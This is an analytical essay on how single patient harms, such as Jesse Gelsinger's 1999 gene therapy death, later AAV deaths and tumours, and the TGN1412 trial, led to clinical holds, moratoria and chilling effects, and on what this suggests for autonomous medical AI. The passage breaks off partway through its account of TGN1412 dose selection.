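# Single incidents that halted biomedical technologies, and what they suggest for autonomous AI in medicine

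## Kinds of halt and kinds of medical AI

Harm to one patient or a handful sometimes halts a drug, medical device or operation. A regulator suspends the trials, a hospital closes a programme, or investors and volunteers gradually withdraw. The best-known case is gene therapy, which tries to treat disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, usually carried by a disabled virus (the "vector"). In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died four days after receiving gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania, and many histories date the field's lost years from his death.

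Other technologies survived far greater harm. Thalidomide, a sedative, injured thousands of children around 1960. Companies pulled the drug and governments tightened the law, but drug development carried on. The first person to receive a transplanted human heart, in 1967, died on the eighteenth day, as *Heart Transplant* recounts, and the operation is now routine. The number of victims alone therefore cannot explain why one death damaged a whole field in 1999. *Assessing the Artificial Heart* (Swazey, Watkins and Fox, 1986) raised a similar puzzle about artificial hearts, which drew extraordinary controversy even though surgeons had implanted very few and the results were much like those of other new treatments for desperately ill people. The question has become practical again because software now makes some medical decisions without a clinician's approval, and a death blamed on such software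 might end one product or set back all of them.

### Six ways a technology stops

A halt, in the broad sense, is any stop in the use or development of a technology, whoever imposes it and however long it lasts. Halts differ most in scope, which can be one trial, one institution, one product, a class of products or a whole field.

The most formal kind is the clinical hold. Before testing a new drug or gene therapy in people in the United States, the company or university responsible (the "sponsor") files an investigational new drug application, or IND, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A clinical hold is an FDA order that delays or suspends some or all of the studies under that application. During a hold, researchers may not treat anyone new, and patients already in the study stop the treatment unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The National Institutes of Health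 (NIH), which funds much of the research, and its advisory committee on gene experiments could only make recommendations, because only FDA had the power to stop a trial (BioWorld, 2003).

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a clinical hold. For an early trial they include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risk. FDA can therefore impose a hold before anyone has been harmed. The agency gives the example of a plan to dose every volunteer at the same time with a product that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. FDA may order a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered each point, FDA has 30 days to reply, and the trial stays stopped until the agency gives notice that it may continue. Under *Clinical holds and requests for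 modification* (2010), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, FDA may class an application as inactive once all its studies have been on hold for a year. The agency can also terminate an application, and the sponsor must then end every study under it.

One hold can cover several trials. On 21 January 2000 FDA (2000) stopped work under eight applications from Pennsylvania's Institute for Human Gene Therapy with a single letter. The agency based the order on serious failures of oversight that its inspectors had found in one study, and which it feared were also present in the other seven, rather than on the death itself. The delay then had some of the effect of a ban. A year later the university planned to drop six of the eight trials and asked to resume two, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001). Its provost, Robert Barchi, said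 that the scientific rationale for many of the trials had passed.

In an institutional suspension, a hospital or university halts work done there for as long as it chooses. In May 2000 the University of Pennsylvania went further than the FDA's hold by confining its gene therapy institute to animal and laboratory work. Other departments of the medical school would run any later human trials, as California Healthline's *UPenn Institute Halts Research on Humans* reported.

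Sponsors and investigators can also stop voluntarily. A voluntary pause usually covers one trial or one sponsor's programme and ends when the people who called it are satisfied. Thompson (2000), in FDA's consumer magazine, described several such pauses in the months after the 1999 death, including two experiments sponsored by the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and haemophilia studies at a Boston hospital.

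A moratorium is a suspension of a class of treatments or a whole field, imposed by a regulator or the profession and meant to last until researchers have solved stated problems. In September 2002 the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), Germany's regulator for vaccines and biological medicines, hosted a meeting with a commission of the German Medical Association and then announced that no further patients should receive cells modified with retroviruses "until further decisions have been made". In January 2003 FDA placed clinical holds on all active trials that used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells. In scope and purpose, these holds amounted to a moratorium. FDA eased the restriction in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*.

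A moratorium called by the profession has no legal force and works by consent. American biologists suspended certain genetic engineering experiments this way in the 1970s. Swazey and Fox had already studied the pattern in heart valve surgery, in a 1970 essay on what they called the clinical moratorium. Because such a moratorium is voluntary, a determined individual can keep preparing for its end. *Follow Your Heart* describes how the surgeon Terence English went on training staff and transplanting pig hearts in Cambridge during Britain's moratorium on heart transplants.

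In a market withdrawal, the maker stops selling an approved product or the regulator revokes its approval. The halt covers only that product and ends, if it ever does, when the maker returns to the market with the regulator's agreement. A withdrawal can happen without an injury. In 2012, Glybera became the first gene therapy approved in the European Union. *Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) put its price at 1.11 million euros per patient. Its maker let the licence lapse in 2017 because of a lack of buyers.

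The last kind is the chilling effect, a fall in investment, research or product launches that no authority ordered and none can lift. Its boundaries are unclear, and it is the hardest kind to prove. Hanna and colleagues counted gene therapy trials worldwide by year and found peaks of 117 in 1999 and 120 in 2008, a drop between 2009 and 2012, and a record 163 in 2015. They attribute the declines to published reports of adverse events. That may be right, but they had no comparison group of similar technologies without such reports, and the later drop also followed the 2008 financial crisis, when money for new ventures was short everywhere.

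Popular accounts conflate these six under the word "halted". The headline of Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* refers to the whole field, but the trials the article describes as stopped are those at the University of Pennsylvania. The Daily Pennsylvanian used "moratorium" for the eight clinical holds. Scholars also conflate them. According to *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches*, the early deaths and leukaemias "basically brought the development of gene-therapy-based therapeutics to a halt".

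Thompson's account from 2000 is more exact. FDA stopped the trial in which the death occurred, then the university's other gene therapy trials, then trials at a second hospital, St. Elizabeth's in Boston, where researchers had broken protocol. It also briefly suspended two liver cancer studies that resembled the Pennsylvania one. Work continued elsewhere, and in June 2000 a team from Philadelphia, Stanford and the company Avigen reported promising results in six haemophilia patients. The effect on the wider field was mostly a chilling one. Philip Noguchi, who ran FDA's gene therapy division, told Thompson that participation in trials was "way down" because the public did not know what to make of the news. The distinction matters for undoing the damage, because a regulator can lift a clinical hold with a letter but cannot decide when frightened volunteers and investors return.

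### Trial phases and attributable harm

Researchers test a new treatment in stages. A phase 1 trial, usually in a few dozen people at most, looks mainly for a tolerable dose; the first of these is called the first-in-human trial. Phase 2 tries the treatment in perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and phase 3 compares it with existing care in hundreds or thousands. Small trials reveal only frequent harms. If none of *n* patients suffers a given injury, its true rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence, the approximate solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. A trial of 60 people could therefore miss an injury that affects one patient in 20, and a trial of 3,000 could miss one that affects one in 1,000. About 95 percent of the 2,335 gene therapy trials that Hanna and colleagues counted up to 2015 were phase 1 or phase 2.

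An adverse event is anything bad that happens to a patient's health during a study, whatever the cause. Attributable harm is an injury that investigators can trace to the technology rather than to the illness or to chance. This difference partly explains what happened in gene therapy in 1999. Federal agencies found that 691 volunteers in gene therapy experiments had died or fallen ill in the seven years before, and that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of these cases, according to the history magazine Distillations. LeRoy Walters, a former chairman of NIH's advisory committee, gave Thompson a different count for one common type of trial, 35 to 37 reports out of 970 serious adverse events. By either count, researchers had reported more than nine in ten cases late or not at all, and none of those cases had disrupted the field.

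Under-reporting is one reason, and another is probably that many of these volunteers were already gravely ill. Cancer was the target in 64 percent of gene therapy trials, and when a cancer patient dies during a trial, the cancer is the obvious explanation. Gelsinger's disease was under control with diet and drugs. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* describes his risk of serious complications as minimal as long as he kept to that regimen, which left the treatment as the only plausible cause of his death.

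### A scale of autonomy for medical AI

The same medical software can often work with or without a clinician's signature. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from a system's capabilities. They grade AI agents on five levels, according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Medicine needs only a shorter scale, based on whether a clinician must approve a medical decision before it takes effect.

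At the lowest level, software advises a clinician by supplying a measurement, a score or a suggestion, and the clinician makes the decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill for their services. Its *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* gives as examples programs that take measurements from electrocardiograms and heart ultrasound, or analyse chest images.

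At the next level, software does the whole task under review, and a clinician approves the result before anything happens to the patient. Utah's pilot of a prescription-renewal chatbot was at this level in July 2026. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were still checking every order and that the company expected to drop that check soon. Software that drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to sign is also at this level. If the reviewer signs everything unread, the software is in practice operating one level higher.

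Autonomous medical AI is software whose medical decision takes effect without a clinician approving it. The standard example is a program from Digital Diagnostics that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and returns a diagnosis without a specialist reading the images. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, which the company publishes, also includes in its definition of autonomy that the system's creator assumes the medical liability.

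Other scales use the same words differently. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, divides "autonomous" software into three levels. At Level I a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation, so this report would class such software as advising or as acting under review. At Level II the software goes ahead unless someone uses a reasonable opportunity to stop it, and at Level III it starts treatment automatically while a physician monitors the results. Both count as autonomous medical AI here because the decision takes effect if nobody intervenes. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) is much stricter. Its top level requires software to run an entire clinical workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and no current system fully meets that standard. The retinal program makes only one decision on its own, but that is enough to raise the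 question of who is responsible for an error.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on what brings a halt, and each has different weaknesses. Case histories give the order of events, the stated reasons and who acted on them, but they cannot show what would have happened without the accident. *Small populations, big impact*, a 2026 article on gene therapy for rare diseases, argues that reactions to press coverage of gene therapy's accidents have at times been disproportionate. Others would say the reaction was justified, given the rule violations that investigators found in 2000. The history of one field cannot settle the disagreement. Famous cases are also a skewed sample, because historians seldom write about deaths that changed nothing.

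Statistical studies of patents, trials or product launches can supply the missing comparison if they include similar technologies that had no accident. They can then estimate the size of a chilling effect, though rarely the motives behind it, and their accuracy depends on how closely the technologies match. Experiments on judgement are best at establishing cause. Researchers describe the same injury to two randomly assigned groups, blame a doctor in one version and a machine in the other, and compare the reactions. But the participants are usually members of the public reading about invented patients, not the regulators, hospital boards and insurers who halt technologies.

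Deployed medical AI is used on real patients and makes real errors, but its effects have so far rarely been measured. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A medical AI product with no reported harms may therefore be safe, or its harms may not have been studied.

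## Gene therapy: the 1999 death, the leukaemias and the deaths of 2025 and 2026

### The trial and the four days

The trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died tested a treatment for ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency. OTC is a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of nitrogen from protein. Without enough OTC, ammonia builds up in the blood and damages the brain. The gene lies on the X chromosome, so the severe form mostly affects boys. A boy with no working enzyme falls into a coma within days of birth, and most survivors have lasting brain damage. Gelsinger had a mild form and volunteered hoping to help others with the disease.

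James Wilson, who directed the University of Pennsylvania institute that ran the trial, explained in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009) why his team tested the treatment on adults who were nearly well. They had considered newborns in crisis, but thought that the parents of a dying baby could not give free consent. Regulators and oversight committees endorsed the choice of adults, but it exposed people with little or no illness to an unknown risk. Wilson later questioned the decision.

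The trial was an ordinary dose escalation, planned for six groups of three volunteers. The first group would receive a very low dose, and each later group's dose would be half a logarithm (about threefold) higher than the last, making the top dose about 300 times the lowest. The investigators waited between volunteers within a group and sent FDA a review of the results before moving to the next dose. They treated the first volunteer on 7 April 1997 and took almost two and a half years to treat eighteen. After a severe liver reaction in the fourth group, FDA required one extra volunteer there, according to FDA (2002), a notice in its proceedings to disqualify Wilson as a clinical investigator. Gelsinger was therefore the eighteenth person treated but only the second at the top dose.

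The vector was an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, which the researchers had disabled and loaded with a normal OTC gene. Monkeys given very high doses of an early version had suffered liver damage and a clotting disorder, and had died or needed euthanasia. For the human trial, the team used a third-generation version that mice tolerated much better, at a top dose one-seventeenth of the dose that had harmed the monkeys. Wilson's team believed this gave a safety margin of 100- to 1,000-fold. Baboons given the planned human doses showed only minor, temporary changes. *Gene therapy for urea cycle defects* gives Gelsinger's dose as 6 × 10^11 vector particles per kilogram of body weight, and *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* gives the total as 3.8 × 10^13.

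On 13 September 1999 doctors infused the vector into the artery that supplies Gelsinger's liver. A 19-year-old woman had already received the same dose and had only fever, flu-like symptoms and some abnormal blood results that soon passed. Gelsinger developed a fever and blood clots throughout his body within hours. Mark Batshaw, the principal investigator, told Smaglik that the change was "like falling off a cliff" (*Investigators Ponder What Went Wrong*). Inflammation spread through his patient's body, Gelsinger's organs failed, and he died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion.

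The likely cause was a reaction of the innate immune system, which attacks invaders at once, without having to learn to recognise them. According to Wilson, proteins in the virus's outer shell, or capsid, probably triggered immune cells to release a surge of inflammatory signals. The vector cannot work without those proteins. The third-generation vector differed from its predecessors in its genes, so the improvement the team had counted on did not reduce this danger.

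No one yet knows why Gelsinger reacted and the woman did not. Her blood levels of interleukin-6, an inflammatory signal, rose only briefly, while his stayed very high. He also had more antibodies against adenovirus, perhaps from an earlier infection, but later experiments in mice and monkeys did not find that such antibodies made so dramatic a difference. In a more direct test, described in *Cytokine Responses*, researchers mixed the vector with blood taken from Gelsinger before his treatment and exposed immune cells to the mixture. The cells produced very large amounts of interleukin-6. Something already in his blood may therefore have primed the reaction, and the trial had no way to screen for it.

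### What investigators found, and the university's reply

Most of FDA's charges concerned how the trial was run. Under the protocol's stopping rule, one severe ("Grade III") reaction would halt the study, and two milder ("Grade II") reactions would pause it until FDA and two ethics boards accepted an explanation. FDA found that the team had continued after two volunteers developed Grade III liver reactions, and had not reported Grade III reactions in the fourth, fifth and sixth groups to the ethics boards as the protocol required. In August 1999, about a month before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson told the university's board that "no serious adverse effects have occurred".

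FDA also disputed whether Gelsinger should have been in the trial. The limit for ammonia in the blood was 70 micromoles per litre, and one male volunteer's readings were 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. FDA blacked out the names in its notice, but Wilson confirms that the agency objected to Gelsinger's ammonia levels. Wilson answered that ammonia fluctuates a great deal in this disease and that the clinicians saw no medical significance in readings around the limit, but he conceded that the protocol did not allow for that judgement. He had also agreed with FDA in December 1996 that men, whose condition might be more fragile, would enter each dose group only as its third member, but Gelsinger was the second in his group.

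The monkey deaths that caused the most trouble came from a separate cancer project, in which researchers gave three monkeys high doses of adenoviral vectors in October 1998. Two developed a severe clotting disorder and had to be killed. The third received the type of vector used in the OTC trial and survived, but showed signs of the same disorder. The OTC team decided that these results added nothing new and could wait for the next annual report. They treated another volunteer on 17 November 1998 without changing the consent form.

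Financial interests made all of this look worse. Wilson had founded Genovo, a gene therapy company, and both he and the university owned stock in it. The university had limited his share to less than 30 percent, without voting rights, and had made him give up royalties. The consent form disclosed the financial interest on page 11. Genovo did not sponsor the trial or pay for it directly. Wilson at first thought the accusation was unfounded, but he later concluded that nobody could rule out that the financial interest had influenced his decisions, and that disclosing it had not been enough.

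The institute sent FDA a 28-page rebuttal in February 2000. According to the summary in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac, *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA*, the institute argued that every volunteer had given informed consent and that staff had documented each one's eligibility. It admitted sending toxicity reports late, but said FDA had already had them for more than six months when it let the trial proceed to the sixth group. It also said that the two monkeys that died had received different genetic material, and that all three monkeys had received about 17 times the top human dose. The institute said no evidence linked Gelsinger's ammonia level or his sex to his death, and that FDA had never claimed the ammonia level had caused it.

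BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000) reported that the FDA completely rejected the reply. Nine years later, Wilson accepted that a number of the allegations had merit and called the failures inexcusable, but denied any intent to mislead. He and his colleagues settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing. According to Yarborough's *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public's trust* (2025), the university paid more than $500,000 and Wilson's clinical research was restricted for five years.

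Both sides overstated how clear it is whether following the rules would have saved Gelsinger. Stopping at the first Grade III reaction would have forced a discussion with the FDA, but the FDA allowed the trial to continue once it had the data. Enforcing the ammonia limit would have kept him out of the trial, and another volunteer would probably have received the top dose, perhaps with no more than a fever.

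### Which trials stopped

The institute stopped the OTC trial immediately after the death and never treated another volunteer in it. From 30 November 1999 to 19 January 2000, FDA inspectors examined the trial's records. FDA imposed the clinical hold on the institute's eight applications on 21 January. Its letter required the institute to submit a detailed plan for monitoring its trials, naming the people responsible, before the hold could be lifted. For every study, the institute also had to state that the investigators had complied with the protocol and regulations, or report each failure and its remedy.

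Wilson recalls that the institute was running seven trials at the time, but Halim's *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* reported eight. The letter supports Halim's count, and Wilson may have left out the OTC trial. In March FDA extended the suspension indefinitely. BioCentury described it as covering all gene therapy research at the university, but Seachrist (2000) reported more precisely that it applied to trials the institute sponsored and would last until the institute corrected the violations. In July, after the university announced that its departments would run any future human trials, FDA sent Wilson another warning, 15 pages long, about the institute's animal laboratory, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000).

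Some later accounts describe a national stoppage, which the documents do not support. Huxiu's *基因治疗，与18岁少年之死* (2026), a Chinese article on the case, says the whole industry was halted for inspection and then frozen for a decade. A legal stop across the United States would have required holds on every sponsor's trials, but FDA's January letter went to one sponsor. Other trials paused separately, as Thompson described in 2000, and researchers elsewhere went on treating patients.

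Another set of suspensions may have added to the confusion. Around the same time, according to Wilson, several institutions, including Duke University and the University of Oklahoma, temporarily shut down all their clinical research because of concerns about how they oversaw it. The shutdowns affected drug and device research as well as gene therapy, but only at those institutions.

The new rules, by contrast, applied nationally. FDA and NIH tightened their monitoring of gene therapy trials, increased inspections and created a new system for reporting serious side effects, as Yarborough recounts. Congressional and press inquiries had found that researchers were confused about what they had to report to NIH's advisory committee. The University of Pennsylvania also expanded its own oversight, from four ethics boards with a staff of five in 1999 to eight boards with a staff of 23 in 2008.

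### Leukaemia in children with severe immune deficiency

The next harm came from a treatment that worked. Children with severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID) are born with almost no defence against infection. In trials around 2000, doctors removed blood stem cells from such children, used a retrovirus to insert a working gene, and returned the cells. A retrovirus splices the gene into the cell's own DNA, so every descendant of that cell inherits it, whereas adenoviral DNA stays separate from the chromosomes and gradually disappears. The treatment gave children with the X-linked form, SCID-X1, a lasting immune system.

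The same permanence caused the cancers. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that five patients developed leukaemia from the treatment and one of them died. The vector had inserted itself at *LMO2*, a gene that can drive cancer when active in the wrong cell. A stem cell with that insertion could multiply faster than its neighbours and grow into a leukaemia. Neither the children's underlying disease nor a breach of protocol could explain the cancers.

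FDA responded much more broadly to the leukaemias than to Gelsinger's death. In January 2003 it placed holds on trials that used retroviral vectors in blood stem cells, including trials in which nobody had fallen ill, and it eased the holds about three months later. The holds were broad because the same mechanism might cause harm in any trial that used such a vector in such cells. Their short duration is also understandable, because a child with SCID faces a grave risk without treatment.

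Researchers then built self-inactivating vectors, whose own genetic switches stop working after insertion, and turned to lentiviruses, a group of retroviruses with a safer pattern of insertion. But Strimvelis, which later won approval in Europe for another form of SCID, uses a retroviral vector of the original kind, as *Small populations, big impact* notes.

### One slump, several causes

Some histories trace gene therapy's lean years to Gelsinger's death. The timing fits, and there is direct evidence that volunteers stayed away in 2000, but the field had at least three other problems at the time.

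*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* notes that on 3 November 1999 The Washington Post documented six unreported deaths in trials in New York and Boston. Gelsinger's death drew attention to the field, but part of the damage to trust came from what reporters and congressional staff found in other trials. If researchers had reported properly in those trials, his death might have done less harm to the field's reputation.

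The vectors also worked poorly. Even the top dose, which killed Gelsinger, gave the volunteers in his group too little OTC to treat the disease, according to Smaglik. The effect of adenoviral vectors faded, too, as the body lost the added DNA. *The deLIVERed promises of gene therapy* reports that enthusiasm fell sharply for early adenoviral vectors given directly to patients to treat the liver, a narrower loss of confidence than popular histories describe. Other uses of adenoviruses continued, and in 2003 China's regulator approved Gendicine, an adenoviral treatment for head and neck cancer. The leukaemias then damaged confidence in retroviral vectors, the other leading tool, soon after those vectors had produced the field's best result.

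Gene therapy was short of money for reasons unrelated to accidents. In the early 1990s, years before the death, Wilson found it hard to interest companies because the field was new and OTC deficiency was too rare to be a large market. The funding problem has continued since the slump ended. Orchard Therapeutics gave up commercial development of a gene therapy for one form of SCID, even though it had worked in patients, because the company could not make it profitable.

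Gelsinger's death probably determined when the downturn began and what the new rules covered, while poor vectors and poor markets did much to determine how long the downturn lasted. In 2017 the FDA approved Luxturna, its first viral gene therapy for a rare inherited disease, which uses a different virus from the one given to Gelsinger. Estimating how many of the intervening years each cause accounts for requires comparing gene therapy with similar fields, for example by using patent counts after 2002.

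### The deaths and tumours of 2025 and 2026

Luxturna delivers its gene with adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is now the standard vector for treating tissues inside the body and is not known to cause disease in people. But a treatment that must reach muscles or the brain through the bloodstream can require very large doses. In earlier trials, high doses had killed several patients with a rare muscle disease, and the trials then stopped.

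In 2025 three patients died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta Therapeutics treatments that used the same AAV vector. Two were young patients who could no longer walk and had received Elevidys, Sarepta's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of boys. The third, aged 51 according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys*, was in a trial for a different disorder, limb girdle muscular dystrophy. In June, after the second Duchenne death, Sarepta itself stopped shipping Elevidys for patients who cannot walk. In July the FDA placed the company's limb girdle trials on hold and asked it to suspend the remaining Elevidys shipments.

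WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) reported that Sarepta, which had recently laid off 500 people, took the unusual step of refusing to halt shipments. It paused them within days. AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) adds that FDA revoked the "platform technology" designation it had granted Sarepta the month before. The designation lets a company reuse evidence about a shared component when it seeks approval for further products.

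The pause for most patients lasted about a week. On 28 July FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who can walk, after concluding that the recent death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment. Fierce Pharma found the reversal scientifically puzzling, since FDA's statement addressed none of the three deaths that had prompted its request for a pause. Resuming shipments only for patients who can walk had some logic, however, because all three patients who died had been unable to walk. AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025) confirmed that shipments for patients who cannot walk were still on voluntary hold at the end of the month.

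CAP-002, an AAV treatment from the American company Capsida for a severe disorder of brain development, had the shortest time from first patient to final closure. FDA cleared the trial in May 2025. In September the first patient, a girl aged three years and eleven months, received the treatment and died of brain swelling about 65 hours later. Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), a Chinese summary of the case report published in the New England Journal of Medicine on 2 December 2026, puts her dose at about half the highest that monkeys had tolerated. Her liver was not badly damaged. Capsida had re-engineered the capsid to carry the gene across the walls of the brain's blood vessels, and at autopsy the vector was concentrated in the lining of small vessels in the brain and lungs, where the damage was.

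Capsida repeated the monkey experiments with a higher dose and different preventive drugs, and examined the brains after three days instead of several months. The monkeys showed local brain swelling and one died. Because the company had changed several conditions at once, nobody yet knows which of the earlier conditions had kept the harm from being seen. Capsida closed CAP-002 permanently, and closed the trial of CAP-003, a treatment for Parkinson's disease with the same capsid, before any patient had received it.

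Researchers in Shanghai concealed a patient's death, so it halted nothing for more than a year. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder died a week after receiving a gene-editing treatment made for her alone. Editing changes the patient's existing DNA instead of adding a gene. In February 2026 the team, led by Qiu Zilong, published a paper in Nature that omitted both her death and safety warnings from animal tests. Science and the website Retraction Watch exposed the case that July, as Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026) reported.

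Shanghai officials published their findings on 13 November 2026. According to Huxiu's *FDA放行、猴实验过关，3岁发育迟缓女童基因治疗65小时后离世* (2026), they found that the researchers had also accepted money or gifts from the family. Qiu and the paper's first author lost their posts and may not take part in public research projects for five years. These penalties fell on individuals, and the published decision did not suspend gene editing as a whole.

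Tumours can take years to appear. REGENXBIO, another American company, had treated about ten children with RGX-111 for one rare metabolic disease and 32 with RGX-121 for a related one, Hunter syndrome. In January 2026 it reported a brain tumour in one RGX-111 patient, a five-year-old treated four years earlier. *FDA Halts REGENXBIO's MPS Gene Therapies Over Tumor Concern*, a short news summary from BriefGlance, is the source for these numbers. The FDA put both products on hold (Osborne, 2026, *Regenxbio wrestling holds on MPS I, II gene therapy trials*). Curran Simpson, the chief executive, objected that the two were separate therapies and that delay meant further mental decline for boys with Hunter syndrome (RTTNews).

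The hold led the company to scan more patients. On 24 August REGENXBIO (2026) announced that the scans had found small nodules or cysts in the spines of five children who had received RGX-121 three to six years before. None had symptoms, and radiologists thought the growths were likely benign. Doctors do not normally scan the spine in this disease, so no one knows how many untreated children have the same growths. FDA nevertheless put RGX-121 on hold again, and the company delayed its application for approval. FDA had already rejected the therapy once that year over the quality of the evidence for benefit, according to CGTLive's *FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026).

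Approved products raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Zolgensma, an AAV treatment for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy, has improved survival in young children. McKenzie (2026), in *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*, wrote in November that patient advocates were hearing of the cases from their doctors. The reports do not show that Zolgensma caused all nine tumours, because children also develop cancer without gene therapy. Judging the number requires knowing how many children were treated and how often similar untreated children develop tumours.

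### Have halts become narrower and shorter?

The record of formal halts only partly supports the idea that, between the supposed shutdown of 1999 and these recent cases, regulators learned to stop less and restart sooner.

| Start | What stopped | Who stopped it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | The OTC trial | The institute, then FDA | For good |
| January 2000 | Eight applications from one institute | FDA | More than a year |
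| January 2003 | US trials of retroviral vectors in blood stem cells | FDA | About three months before easing |
| June 2025 | Elevidys for patients who cannot walk | Sarepta, voluntarily | Still on hold at the end of July 2025 |
| July 2025 | Elevidys for patients who can walk | Sarepta, at FDA's request | About a week |
| September 2025 | CAP-002, and later CAP-003 | Capsida | For good |
| January 2026 | RGX-111 and RGX-121 | FDA | New hold on RGX-121 from August 2026 |

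Recent halts are narrower than the one in 2003, which covered a whole class of treatments, but not obviously narrower than the one in 2000, when FDA stopped one institution's trials because they shared the same supervisors. In 2025 and 2026, halts spread from one product to others at the same company because the products shared a vector or a similar design. Some of the halted treatments had hurt nobody, and CAP-003 had not been given to any patients. Building several treatments on one capsid helps a company because evidence about the first can support the rest, but a safety problem with one can also raise doubts about the others.

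Duration shows no clear trend either. The shortest pause involved an approved drug that patients were waiting for and a patient group in which none of the deaths had occurred. CAP-002's only patient died, and the explanation came more than a year later. Recent halts may also turn out to be longer than they look now, because a suspension that began in August 2026 has not had time to become a long one.

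The clearer change is that other gene therapy work now continues during a halt. In 2000 the FDA had not approved any gene therapy, so the field consisted entirely of trials, and bad news about one vector affected nearly everyone in it. In September 2026, within weeks of the second hold on RGX-121, the FDA approved a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, an inherited disorder in the same family as the one RGX-121 treats (pharmaphorum, *Ultragenyx gets FDA nod for first Sanfilippo A gene therapy*, 2026). In October it proposed an easier route to approval for personalised treatments that serve different patients with the same disease (Jensen, *FDA unveils guidance for 'plug and play' gene therapies*, 2026). REGENXBIO continued its Duchenne and eye programmes on the ground that they used a different capsid.

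The damage to a single company can still far outlast the order. Sarepta resumed most shipments after about a week. A year later it replaced its chief executive, and *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) described falling sales of Elevidys and new competition. The decline may be due partly to competitors and partly to families and doctors put off by reading about the deaths.

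## The TGN1412 trial: six injured volunteers and a change in trial design

On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men in about an hour. The Pennsylvania gene therapy trial had waited much longer between volunteers. Within 16 hours all six men were in intensive care. None died, and few other trials stopped, but the case changed how researchers choose a first dose and how long they wait between volunteers.

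### The antibody and the tests that missed the danger

TGN1412 was a monoclonal antibody, a protein made in identical copies that attach to one target. Its target was CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. A T cell normally becomes active when its main receptor recognises a foreign fragment, and CD28 only strengthens that signal. TGN1412 was a "superagonist", meaning it could activate T cells through CD28 with almost no signal from the main receptor.

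TeGenero, a spin-off from the University of Würzburg, developed the antibody. The company hoped it would mainly activate regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, and so treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Similar antibodies had worked in rats and mice without visible side effects, according to Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), several of whom worked for the antibody's later owner.

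Macaque monkeys tolerated up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, although TGN1412 binds to their CD28 as strongly as to the human version. Researchers later traced the reaction in people to effector memory T cells, which remain after past infections and respond quickly. Macaque T cells lose their CD28 as they become effector memory cells, while human T cells keep it. Laboratory rodents also failed to predict the reaction because they live in germ-controlled cages and do not develop such cells, according to *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*.

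Tests on human blood failed to reveal the danger for another reason. TGN1412 works only on T cells that receive a weak background signal from contact with neighbouring cells. T cells lose that contact when they move from the tissues into the bloodstream, so cells from a blood sample hardly reacted. The agreement between the three kinds of test was therefore falsely reassuring.

The danger had been partly foreseen. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee on TeGenero notepaper. The writer thought the risk of a "cytokine release syndrome", a flood of inflammatory signals, was low but could not be completely excluded.

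### Two ways to choose a starting dose

TeGenero used the standard method, which starts from the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals. *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation by Sims of AstraZeneca, sets out the steps. In monkeys that dose was 50 mg/kg, equivalent to 16 mg/kg in people after adjusting for body surface area. The usual tenfold safety factor would have allowed a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero applied a factor of 160 and started at 0.1 mg/kg, which looked very cautious. But the calculation assumed that the antibody had the same effect in monkeys as in people.

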